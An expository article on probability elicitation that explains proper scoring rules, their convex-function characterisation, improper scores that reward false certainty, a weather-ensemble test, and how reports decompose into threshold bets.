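# Eliciting probabilities with proper scoring rules, bets and stochastic policies

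## Reports, bets and choice probabilities

Probability elicitation means finding out what probability a person or artificial agent assigns to an event. Weather services elicit probabilities from forecasters, and experimental economists do so from volunteers. Some theorists have recently tried to infer artificial agents' probabilities from their behaviour, without asking the agents anything.

Suppose a bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and somebody is about to draw one without looking. The event of interest is that the ball is red, which has probability 0.7. An agent (a person, or a program that chooses actions) has already looked into the bag, and an observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks red is. The observer can ask for a number. The observer can also offer a bet, a choice between a ticket that wins on red and a ticket that wins on blue, and see which one the agent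 takes. If the agent does not always choose the same way, the observer can offer the choice many times and count how often the agent picks each ticket. These methods often give different figures.

### Four probabilities that can differ

The *true probability*, p, is the chance of the event in the environment, given the information at hand. The environment is whatever outside the agent determines the outcome, which here is the bag and the draw. The *belief*, b, is the probability that the agent assigns to the event. An agent that mistakenly counted six red balls has b = 0.6 although p = 0.7. The *report*, r, is the number the agent states when asked. The *choice probability*, q, is the probability that the agent picks a given bet, here the ticket on red.

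Suppose the agent counted correctly, so that b = 0.7. When asked for a number, it says 0.6, perhaps because a cautious figure is less embarrassing if the ball is blue. When offered the tickets, it takes red every time, so q = 1. The agent's reasoning is sound, because stating a number has different consequences from picking a ticket, and red is the better ticket on every draw even though blue sometimes comes up.

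| Agent | p | b | r | q | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly, understates, always backs red | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Counts six red balls, says so, always backs red | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Counts correctly, says so, backs red seven times in ten | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 |

The agent that understates and the agent that miscounts give the same report and make the same choices, so an observer who sees only these cannot tell them apart. The agent whose four numbers all agree wins least often. An agent that wanted to win and held a belief of 0.7 would not choose with probability 0.7, though such a choice probability may look like a direct expression of that belief.

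Not everyone accepts that p exists. The statistician Leonard J. Savage held that probability is personal and depends on what an individual is prepared to act on. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the last section of Savage's 1971 paper on elicitation, explains that on this view there is no fixed but unknown true probability behind the one a person settles on after using all the logic and experience available. The dispute hardly matters for a bag of balls, since anyone who knows the contents will say 0.7, but it matters more for an oil well that a company will drill once. From here on, b equals p in every worked example unless otherwise stated, to keep errors of belief separate from errors of reporting and choosing.

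### Expected value, utility, policies and goals

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 on red and nothing on blue has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $0 = $7. An agent can calculate only with its own belief, so it chooses using the expected value under b, although its actual average payoff is the expected value under p.

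People do not always value money in proportion to its amount, so the price an agent puts on a bet can misrepresent its belief. *Utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent, and decision theory assumes that a rational agent maximises expected utility rather than expected money. If an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives and it believes red has probability 0.7, the $10 ticket on red has an expected utility of 0.7 × √10, or about 2.21. A certain $4.90 has the same utility, so the agent would swap the ticket for anything above $4.90. An observer who estimated the agent's belief by dividing that price by the $10 prize would get 0.49 and wrongly conclude that the agent thinks red slightly less likely than blue.

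A *goal*, meaning a condition that the course of events either meets or fails to meet, avoids this problem. If the agent cares only about succeeding, there are only two outcomes to value, so curvature in its utility function cannot arise. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, expected utility equals the probability of success.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation and each goal, a probability for each available action. If those probabilities are all 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic; otherwise it is *stochastic*, and the agent may act differently on two occasions that are alike in every respect. Stochastic policies are common in machine learning. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a paper on what competent behaviour implies about an agent's internal model of the world, starts from the simplest case. The agent has two actions, L and R, which succeed with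 probabilities u_L and u_R. Its policy picks L with probability q and R with probability 1 − q. The probability that it succeeds is then

V = q·u_L + (1 − q)·u_R.

For the bag, let L be the ticket on red and R the ticket on blue, so that V = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. Success rises linearly with q. Tossing a fair coin between the tickets wins 50% of the time, choosing red with probability 0.7 wins 58% of the time, and always choosing red wins 70% of the time, which is the maximum. Neither r nor b appears in the formula, so the agent's belief can affect its success only through q, and its report, if it makes one, has no effect on success.

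The tickets are an example of a *betting goal*, in which the agent commits to one of two options and succeeds only if the condition attached to that option comes true. In Nayebi's environments, the agent makes this commitment with the first action of a longer task. One opening action commits the agent to a certain change of state happening at most k times in n attempts, and the other commits it to the change happening more than k times. The agent must then make the attempts. When the agent can observe only part of its surroundings, it signals its choice through what Nayebi calls a "report bit". The name is a little misleading, because the bit (L or R) gives only the side the agent chose and not a probability.

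### From betting odds to scoring rules

The idea that bets reveal beliefs is older than the practice of scoring forecasts. Its usual sources are the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, dates Ramsey's publication of the idea to 1931 and de Finetti's to 1931 and 1937. Savage's lecture *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice* describes de Finetti's account as close to Ramsey's but independent of it.

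The simplest betting account identifies a person's probability for red with the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if the ball is red. Prices for different tickets must be consistent, because someone who will pay $0.70 for the ticket on red and $0.40 for the ticket on blue can end up spending $1.10 on a pair that is certain to return exactly $1. The person must also be willing to take either side of the bet. If they knew in advance that they would only be buying, they would have an incentive to quote a low price, which would reflect bargaining more than belief.

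The account also assumes that there is an exact number to find. According to Suppes, almost everyone who has thought about measuring belief in this tradition admits to some unease about always asking for the next decimal place. In passages of the 1971 paper that Sono quotes, Savage calls vagueness a major obstacle to learning even one's own probabilities. Savage also reports a general feeling among people who had experimented on themselves that regular practice with scoring rules helps, a benefit Savage thought promising but hard to test. So b = 0.7, stated without a margin of error, is an idealisation, and it is easier to accept for a bag of balls than for most things people want forecasts of.

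Scoring rules came out of a practical dispute about weather forecasts. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned that the forecast they believed did not always get the best score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called departing from one's belief to get a better score "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score meant to remove the temptation. For each occasion, it sums the squared differences between the probability given to each category of weather and the outcome, which is 1 if that category occurred and 0 if it did not. The final score is the average of these sums over all occasions, and ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

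Brier's score is a penalty, so lower is better. His illustration used ten forecasts of rain or no rain, on occasions when it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to give rain a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42; giving it 0.2 every time scores 0.44. The seven dry occasions in ten match the seven favourable cases in ten in the bag example. A forecaster who said every time that it was certain to stay dry would be right seven times but score 0.6. Putting a minus sign in front of Brier's score turns it into a reward, and the scores in later examples are all rewards.

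Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with showing that the quadratic score gives forecasters an incentive to state their most accurate estimate. Brier arguably proved slightly less. He asserts that the score encourages unbiased estimates, but his formula for the best forecast covers only a forecaster who repeats the same forecast on every occasion. The gap is small, because the same algebra covers a single event if the forecaster's beliefs replace the observed frequencies in the formula.

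At almost the same time, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a different score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, suggested this score as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy published a paper that Waghmare and Ziegel regard as the first clear statement of what makes a score proper. It also described every proper score for a finite number of possible outcomes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Claude Shannon had put the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*, and warned that there was less in it than Shubik remembered.

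The property is now called propriety. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting b maximises the agent's expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the word to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy and the general idea to Good. They also extend the theory from finite lists of outcomes to almost any kind of probability distribution. Their paper was published in a journal in 2007 and is still the standard reference.

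Savage's 1971 paper, which came between McCarthy's and Gneiting and Raftery's, is mathematical except for its tenth and final section, which is about practice. One example there, which Sono reproduces, connects scoring rules with bets. A company is going to drill an oil well and wants a geologist's opinion of the yield. It could pay the geologist according to a proper scoring rule. It could also offer to sell the geologist shares in the well at various prices, which Savage treats as one way of implementing a proper scoring rule. Each offer is a bet that the geologist accepts or declines, and the company can infer the geologist's opinion of the yield from the highest price the geologist accepts.

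### When nobody asks for a number

Savage's geologist never has to state a probability, but is still asked for one indirectly, through a whole schedule of prices. A single choice between red and blue reveals much less. An agent that wants to win and always takes the ticket on red has shown only that b is at least 0.5, since it would do the same with a belief of 0.51 or 0.99. If the agent randomises, even that inference is in doubt, because the observer does not know whether a q of 0.7 reflects uncertainty about the bag, indifference to winning, or a habit of varying its choices.

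A strictly proper scoring rule gives the truthful report a higher expected score than any other report. An agent that only picks a ticket has reported nothing, truthfully or untruthfully, so there is nothing for the rule to score. Nayebi credits the scoring-rule literature, citing Savage as well as Gneiting and Raftery, but the theorems use probabilities of success in place of truthful reports and allow the policy to be stochastic. Without a report, some other assumption has to connect what the agent does to the probability the observer wants to learn.

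## Choose a scoring rule that makes honest reports optimal

An observer who can ask for a number has to decide how to pay for it. The payment can depend only on the report and the outcome, because the observer never sees the belief. Write S(r, 1) for the reward if the agent reports r and the event happens, and S(r, 0) for the reward if the event does not happen. An agent with belief b that reports r has the *expected score*

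S(r; b) = b·S(r, 1) + (1 − b)·S(r, 0).

In this notation, a scoring rule is proper if S(b; b) ≥ S(r; b) for every belief b and every report r, and strictly proper if equality holds only when r = b. The condition covers every belief because the observer has to fix the payments before knowing b. Neyman (2024), in the theoretical computer science thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses "proper" only for rules that many other authors call strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel follow most of the recent literature in treating scores as penalties to minimise.

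### Three strictly proper scores

The *quadratic score* for a yes-or-no event is 1 − (x − r)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Brier's original penalty adds the squared error for the event to the squared error for its opposite. These errors are always equal, so most people keep just one, as McCutcheon notes in a defence of the logarithmic score. Subtracting the error from 1 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

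An agent that believes red has probability 0.7 and reports r expects

0.7·(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3·(1 − r²) = 0.79 − (r − 0.7)².

If the belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.79, reporting 0.5 gives 0.75, and reporting 1 gives 0.70. For any belief b and report r, the expected score is 1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)². The report appears only in the last term, which reduces the score unless r = b, so the rule is strictly proper.

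The *logarithmic score* gives ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. The derivative of the expected score with respect to r is b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below b and negative when r is above it, so the maximum is again at r = b. The scores are never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero, but only the differences between scores matter to the agent.

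The *spherical score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to work in psychology in the 1960s, gives a reward of r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if the event happens and (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if it does not. We can show geometrically, without calculus, that this makes honest reports optimal. If we draw the report as an arrow from the origin to the point (r, 1 − r) and rescale it to length 1, the reward is the coordinate for the outcome that occurred. The expected score is the length of the arrow for the belief, (b, 1 − b), times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is largest when they point the same way, which happens only when r = b, because the coordinates of each original arrow add up to 1.

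The expected scores for an agent with b = 0.7 are as follows.

| Score | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Logarithmic | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.765 | −∞ |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.700 |

A small lie lowers the expected score only slightly. If an agent believes 0.7 but reports 0.6, its expected quadratic score falls by 0.01, which is ten cents if the observer pays $10 for a perfect score. Multiplying every score by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which report is best. The observer can therefore raise the stakes by multiplying, though larger stakes also bring in the agent's attitude to risk. Savage concluded, in a passage that Sono quotes, that no scoring rule is a bargain for the observer, because respondents work for whatever average wage they find acceptable, and the observer can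 reach that wage under any rule by adding or subtracting a fixed sum.

### Every proper score comes from a convex curve

The three scores look unrelated, but a single recipe produces them and every other proper score. It starts from a *convex* function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Let G′(r) be the slope of the curve at r. The *Savage representation* is

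S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r),

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r).

Every score of this form is proper, and every proper score has this form, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores. If the curve is *strictly* convex, meaning no part of it is straight, the score is strictly proper.

The formulas describe the tangent to the graph of G, drawn from 0 to 1, at the reported value. The tangent's height at the right edge is the reward if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the reward if it does not. The quadratic score comes from G(b) = 1 − b + b², a shallow bowl with height 1 at both edges and 0.75 in the middle. At r = 0.7, the bowl has height 0.79 and slope 0.4, so the tangent's height is 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at the right edge and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at the left edge. These are the rewards that 1 − (x − 0.7)² gives for red and for blue.

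The proof that any convex curve yields a proper score takes one substitution. Put the two formulas into the expected score. The G(r) terms combine to G(r), and the slope is multiplied by b(1 − r) − (1 − b)r, which equals b − r. So

S(r; b) = G(r) + (b − r)·G′(r).

The right-hand side is the height at b of the tangent to the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below any of its tangents, so this height is at most G(b). An honest agent reports r = b and expects exactly G(b), so no other report has a higher expected score. If no part of the curve is straight, each tangent touches it at only one point, so every other report has a lower expected score.

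For the converse, start from any proper score. For a fixed report r, the expected score S(r; b) is a straight line in b, running from S(r, 0) at b = 0 to S(r, 1) at b = 1. Each report gives one such line. Let G(b) be the expected score of an honest agent with belief b. Since honesty is optimal, G(b) is the height of the highest line at b. This makes G convex, because the maximum of a collection of straight lines is always convex. To check this, take any two beliefs and a third between them, and pick the line that is highest at the third. G is at least as high as this line at the two outer beliefs, so the segment joining the points of G there cannot pass below G at the middle belief.

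The line for the report r meets G at b = r and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. Its slope, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), is therefore G′(r). Following the line from the point of contact to the right edge, a distance of 1 − r, gives the formula for S(r, 1), and following it to the left edge, a distance of r, gives the formula for S(r, 0). If the score is strictly proper, the line for r meets the curve only at b = r, so the curve has no straight parts.

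If G has a kink, several lines touch it there without crossing it, and the designer of the score may use the slope of any of them. The logarithmic score gives −∞ to an agent that reports 0 for an event that then happens. The theorem allows this, but it allows an infinite loss only when the agent gave probability zero to the outcome that occurred.

In passages that Sono reproduces, Savage describes every proper scoring rule as a share in a real or fictional business. Each line in the collection represents an action the business could take, with one profit if the event happens and another if it does not. The business promises to take the best action given the probability the agent reports, and the agent receives a small fraction of the profit or loss. An oil company could pay its geologist this way and use the geologist's probabilities to decide where to drill. A geologist who misreports makes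 the company take a decision that is worse by the geologist's own estimate. If the curve has a straight part, the company would take the same action for a whole range of beliefs, so the geologist has no incentive to distinguish between them and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

### Who proved what

Gneiting and Raftery credit the theorem for finite lists of outcomes jointly to McCarthy and Savage. McCarthy's 1956 paper was a short note. In his 1971 paper, Savage made proper scores part of a theory of personal probability and worked out what they mean for someone eliciting an opinion. He was less concerned with mathematical detail and called his own general formula "figurative". In the same month, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result to forecasts given as probability densities.

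Gneiting and Raftery made the finite version rigorous by stating exactly when slopes and scores may be infinite, and they proved a version for outcomes of almost any kind. The outcome can be an air pressure, a direction on a compass or a whole list of quantities, and the report is then a full probability distribution P. Their formula is

S(P, ω) = G(P) − ∫ G\*(P, ω′) dP(ω′) + G\*(P, ω),

where ω is the outcome that occurs and G\*(P, ·) has the role of the slope. The proof is the same as for the bag of balls. An honest forecaster's expected score is the highest of many functions, each of which is linear in the forecaster's belief, so it is convex, and the score for any particular report is a tangent to it. The generality is useful because forecasters are often uncertain about a quantity and not just about whether something will happen.

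### What a false report costs

The same graph shows how much an agent loses by misreporting. An agent with belief b that reports r gives up

d(b, r) = G(b) − G(r) − (b − r)·G′(r),

the vertical gap at b between the curve and the tangent drawn at r. Mathematicians call this gap a *Bregman divergence*. For the quadratic score it is (b − r)². For the logarithmic score it is b·ln(b/r) + (1 − b)·ln((1 − b)/(1 − r)), which information theorists know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

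Neyman points out that the gap also measures how much an honest mistake lowers the average score. Suppose the true probability of red is 0.7, but the agent miscounts and honestly reports 0.6. Its average quadratic score is 0.01 lower than if it had counted correctly and reported 0.7. An agent that counted correctly but deliberately reported 0.6 would lose the same 0.01, so a low score is no evidence that an agent lied.

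Under most scores, the expected loss from misreporting changes if the belief and the report are swapped. With the logarithmic score, an agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses 0.154 on average compared with reporting honestly, while an agent that believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 loses 0.116. Savage proved in 1971 that, for a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score is the only proper score that always makes these two losses equal, up to rescaling and other changes that do not affect incentives.

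For a smooth curve the argument is short. Setting d(b, r) = d(r, b) and rearranging gives

2·(G(b) − G(r)) = (b − r)·(G′(b) + G′(r)).

Differentiating with respect to b gives G′(b) − G′(r) = (b − r)·G″(b), where G″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Exchanging b and r gives G′(b) − G′(r) = (b − r)·G″(r). So G″ is constant, which means G is quadratic and the cost is proportional to (b − r)².

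Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs have taken up the result. *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, proves a version in which total confidence has an inaccuracy of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The theorem is a good reason to choose the Brier score only for someone who already wants symmetry, and it is not obvious why an observer should want it. Reporting a belief of 0.7 as 0.9 may well do more harm, or less, to someone who acts on the forecasts than reporting a belief of 0.9 as 0.7.

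### Plausible scores that fail

A simple way to reward accuracy is to give the agent a score equal to the probability it assigned to whatever happened. This *linear score* is r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. With b = 0.7, the expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is the formula for the chance of winning with the two tickets, with r in place of q. The honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. An agent that understands the scoring will therefore report 1 whenever its belief is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. The same problem occurs with more than two outcomes. Neyman gives the example of a forecaster who thinks the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%, and who expects a score of 0.54 for reporting those chances but 0.70 for reporting a 100% chance of sun. Using the logarithm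 of the probability assigned to the actual outcome makes the score strictly proper.

The *zero-one score* is 1 if the agent gave the higher probability to the outcome that occurred, 0 if it gave that outcome the lower probability, and 0.5 if it reported 0.5. Meteorologists call its average the success rate. It is proper, because an agent with b = 0.7 expects 0.70 from an honest report and cannot do better. But the agent also expects 0.70 if it reports 0.51 or 0.99, so the score is not strictly proper. Its curve is a V whose two straight sides meet at one half. In Savage's terms, the business can only back red or back blue, and all that matters about the report is which of them it favours. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed how to build other proper scores by combining two-way choices like this one at different thresholds.

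Statisticians have also proposed improper scores for comparing models. One of them, the predictive model choice criterion, is meant to favour forecasts that are both accurate and precise. It penalises a forecast for the squared distance between its average and the outcome, and again for its own variance. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster does best under this score by stating the average as if it were certain, because reporting any variance adds to the penalty.

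Skill scores are harder to recognise as a problem, because they start from a score that may be proper. Some places have more predictable weather than others, so a forecaster in an easy location can get better raw scores than a more competent colleague elsewhere. To allow for this, meteorologists compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain:

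skill = (forecaster's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who does no better than the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper.

The problem is that the denominator depends on the outcome. Suppose a single forecast is evaluated with the quadratic score against a reference forecast of 0.6. The skill is then 1 − (x − r)²/(x − 0.6)². The denominator is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Errors therefore count for more than twice as much when the event happens, so the forecaster can increase the expected skill by reporting a probability higher than their belief. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report has an expected skill of 0.198, while a report of 0.84 has an expected skill of 0.300.

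The distortion shrinks as the record grows, because each outcome then has less effect on the average in the denominator. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible with many independent forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery accept that result, but reject a claim published in 2004 that the Brier skill score is proper without qualification. The distortion matters little to an agency that scores thousands of forecasts a year, but it can matter to an observer who scores only a handful.

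### A test on weather forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery tested what happens when analysts use improper scores on real data. They took 48-hour-ahead forecasts of sea-level air pressure from a University of Washington system that ran a numerical weather model five times from different starting conditions. The data covered the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000 and contained 16,015 records, each with five forecasts and the pressure later measured.

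The five runs agreed too closely. Their average had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars against the measured pressure, but their typical spread was only 2.13 millibars. Anyone who used the spread to measure uncertainty would have been overconfident by a factor of about 1.55. To correct for this, Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of five forecasts into a normal distribution centred on their average, with a standard deviation of k times the spread. They looked for the value of k between 0 and 5 that gave the best average score. Under a sensible scoring rule, the best k should be above 1.

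| Score | Proper? | Best k |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical | Yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic | Yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 2.41 |
| Linear | No | 0.05 |
| Probability score | No | 0.02 |

The continuous ranked probability score adds up quadratic scores for the events that the pressure is below each possible level. The probability score is the probability that the forecast gave to pressures within one millibar of the measured value. Meteorologists had already used it to evaluate such forecasting systems.

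All the proper scores widened the distributions. The improper ones almost eliminated the uncertainty. A k of 0.05 implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars, but the forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars. An independent check supports the proper scores. If the forecast distributions are right, half of the measured values should fall within the central 50% range of the forecasts, and 90% within the central 90% range. The first happened at k = 1.78 and the second at k = 2.11.

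The analysts in this experiment had no motive to deceive. They chose k to get the best score, just as an agent chooses r, and the linear score rewarded false certainty in both cases. The cause is the same as with the bag of balls. For a continuous quantity, the linear score is the height of the forecast density at the value that occurs, and narrower densities are taller. A forecaster who believes the value follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, expects a score of 0.282 for reporting that belief. Claiming that the value is certain to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely, raises the expected score to 0.383, even though the forecaster believes the claim is probably false. The study covers one region and one family of distributions, but this calculation shows that the failure is not peculiar to its data.

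The proper scores gave different values of k. They all have their maximum at the true distribution, but no value of k turned these forecasts into the true distribution, and propriety does little to determine which of several wrong forecasts should score best. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The logarithmic score gave the largest k because in some records the five runs happened to agree almost perfectly and then all missed. It penalizes such forecasts enormously unless k is large, so a few records strongly influenced the result. Gneiting and Raftery found the continuous ranked probability score less sensitive to extreme cases and recommended it as an alternative.

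### Choosing among the proper scores

In theory, the choice between strictly proper scores should not matter. Savage observed that there are as many proper rules as convex functions, and that an ideal respondent gives the same answer under all of them, even if the payments are tiny. Any reason to prefer one rule must therefore come from how real respondents fall short of the ideal. Savage found the question of which rule to choose "surprisingly unproductive", according to the text that Sono reproduces, and more than fifty years later Neyman still thinks it has received little attention.

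The shape of the curve shows where each score rewards care. If an agent moves its report slightly towards its belief, its expected score rises at the rate (b − r)·G″(r), so correcting a small error gains more where the curve bends more sharply. For the quadratic score, G″ is 2 everywhere, so an error of a given size lowers the expected score by the same amount anywhere on the scale. For the spherical score, G″ falls from about 2.8 in the middle to 1 at the ends. For the logarithmic score, G″ is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 in the middle, about 101 at 0.01, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1.

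Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors about rare events. Suppose an agent thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability but rounds this to zero in its report. Under the quadratic score, rounding lowers its expected score by a trillionth of a point. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is infinite. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before ruling anything out.

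The logarithmic score can impose an infinite penalty, which no one can pay. An observer who uses it for money has to forbid reports near 0 and 1 or cap the loss, and either measure weakens the incentive near 0 and 1, where it is supposed to be strongest. The quadratic and spherical scores are bounded, so the observer knows in advance the most that anyone can win or lose.

Savage doubted that payments could help much with tiny probabilities under any rule. He thought that asking about a large group of similar cases offered only "largely illusory" relief. For example, it would be pointless to bet on whether a newly married couple, the Smiths, will have quadruplets, but one could ask how many sets of quadruplets there will be among the next million American births. (Savage guessed about two.) A real expert, however, would want to take into account that Mrs Smith is herself a twin and very young,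 and nobody could assemble a large number of births that resemble hers in every relevant way.

Another argument for the logarithmic score is that it is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With two outcomes every score is local, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. With three or more, the logarithmic score and its rescaled versions are the only proper scores that are local. Suppose two forecasters both give sun a probability of 0.7, but one divides the remainder equally between cloud and rain while the other gives it all to rain. If the day is sunny, both get the same logarithmic score. Brier's penalty is 0.135 for the forecaster who divided the remainder and 0.18 for the other, although both were equally right about the sun.

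The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who was confident of 21 was more helpful than one who was confident of 35, but a score that follows Bernardo's principle, called a local score, gives no credit for the closer forecast. The disagreement is about what forecasts are for, so mathematics is unlikely to settle it. McCutcheon regards the logarithmic rule as at least the clear favourite, but acknowledges that the quadratic rule is the most popular and that many investigators think each rule has its own uses. Waghmare and Ziegel report that public forecasting websites also differ, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score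 and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

All the scores discussed so far treat the outcomes symmetrically, so swapping the labels "red" and "blue" makes no difference. An observer who cares more about errors in one direction, or at one end of the scale, can start from a lopsided convex curve, and by the theorem the resulting score is still proper. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Robert Winkler called for asymmetric rules, particularly where meteorologists had been using skill scores. Such rules can reward skill while remaining proper.

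Savage suggested paying for effort where the observer most needs it. In his example, the home team may win, lose or draw a match, and the observer cares a lot about the probability of a home win but only a little about the probability of a draw. The observer could offer a small contract that depends on whether the match is drawn, and a separate, larger one that pays according to who wins and pays nothing if there is a draw. The two contracts add up to a single scoring rule, so an ideal respondent would not care whether they were presented separately or together. Savage thought that a human respondent might do better with two, because they would make it clear which question needed more thought.

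## Replace the report with a series of bets

### Each report picks a gamble

A report affects the agent only through the two rewards that go with it. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.7 means accepting 0.91 if the ball is red and 0.51 if it is blue. Reporting 0.6 gives 0.84 or 0.64, reporting 0.5 gives 0.75 either way, and reporting 1 gives 1 or 0. The observer could instead list only these pairs of rewards and ask the agent to pick one. Picking the pair 0.91 and 0.51 would give the observer the same information as reporting 0.7.

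In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs, Healy (2026) starts such a menu with two items. One pays $100 if the event happens and the other pays $100 if it does not, so the choice shows whether the agent's belief is above or below one half. Healy then adds a sure $75, which an agent that maximises expected money prefers whenever its belief is between 0.25 and 0.75. These three items are the quadratic score's rewards for reports of 1, 0 and 0.5, multiplied by $100. Adding the rewards for 0.25 and 0.75 divides the scale into five ranges, and a menu with an item for every possible report reveals the belief exactly. If the menu offers only evenly spaced reports, the best item under the quadratic score is always the one nearest the agent's belief. Healy notes that, among proper scores, only the quadratic score and rescaled versions of it have this property.

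### Every menu is a bundle of threshold bets

Raising the report from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the quadratic score by 0.07 if the ball is red and lowers it by 0.13 if the ball is blue. If the agent believes the ball is red with probability b, the change raises its expected score when 0.07b > 0.13(1 − b), or b > 0.65. So the step between two neighbouring items is a small bet on red, which the agent should accept only if its belief is high enough.

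A *threshold bet* is a choice between a ticket that wins if the event happens and a lottery that wins with a known chance λ, the threshold. The lottery could be a draw from a second bag whose contents everybody has seen. Choosing the ticket over the lottery changes the chance of winning by 1 − λ if the event happens and by −λ if it does not. An agent with belief b therefore expects to gain

b(1 − λ) − (1 − b)λ = b − λ,

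and it should take the ticket if b is above λ.

The steps along the menu of any smooth proper score have the same form. Differentiating the two formulas of the Savage representation shows that as the report rises past λ, the reward changes at the rate (1 − λ)·G″(λ) if the event happens and −λ·G″(λ) if it does not. These are the gain and loss from a threshold bet, multiplied by G″(λ). A report of r is therefore equivalent to taking the ticket at every threshold λ below r and the lottery at every threshold above it, with a stake of G″(λ) at each.

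Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, turned this into a theorem about proper scores in general. As Gneiting and Raftery state it, the score is the best available reward minus a loss for each threshold at which the agent turned out to be on the wrong side:

S(r, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ (1 − λ) ν(dλ), over thresholds from r up to 1,

S(r, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫ λ ν(dλ), over thresholds from 0 up to r.

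Here ν is a *measure*, which assigns a weight of zero or more to every range of thresholds. For a smooth curve, ν(dλ) is G″(λ)dλ. If the ball is red, the ticket was the right choice at every threshold, so the agent loses 1 − λ wherever it took the lottery. If the ball is blue, the agent loses λ wherever it took the ticket.

Honestly reporting b is optimal because it puts the agent on its preferred side of every threshold, however the observer weights them. If the observer gives no weight to the thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, reports of 0.65 and 0.75 lead to the same bets, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. The score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

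The idea of writing a score as an integral predates Schervish's paper. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace it to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credit Schervish with recognising that the integral runs over two-way decisions. The mathematics is fairly light, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes the result as essentially a consequence of Taylor's theorem, which reconstructs a function from its derivatives.

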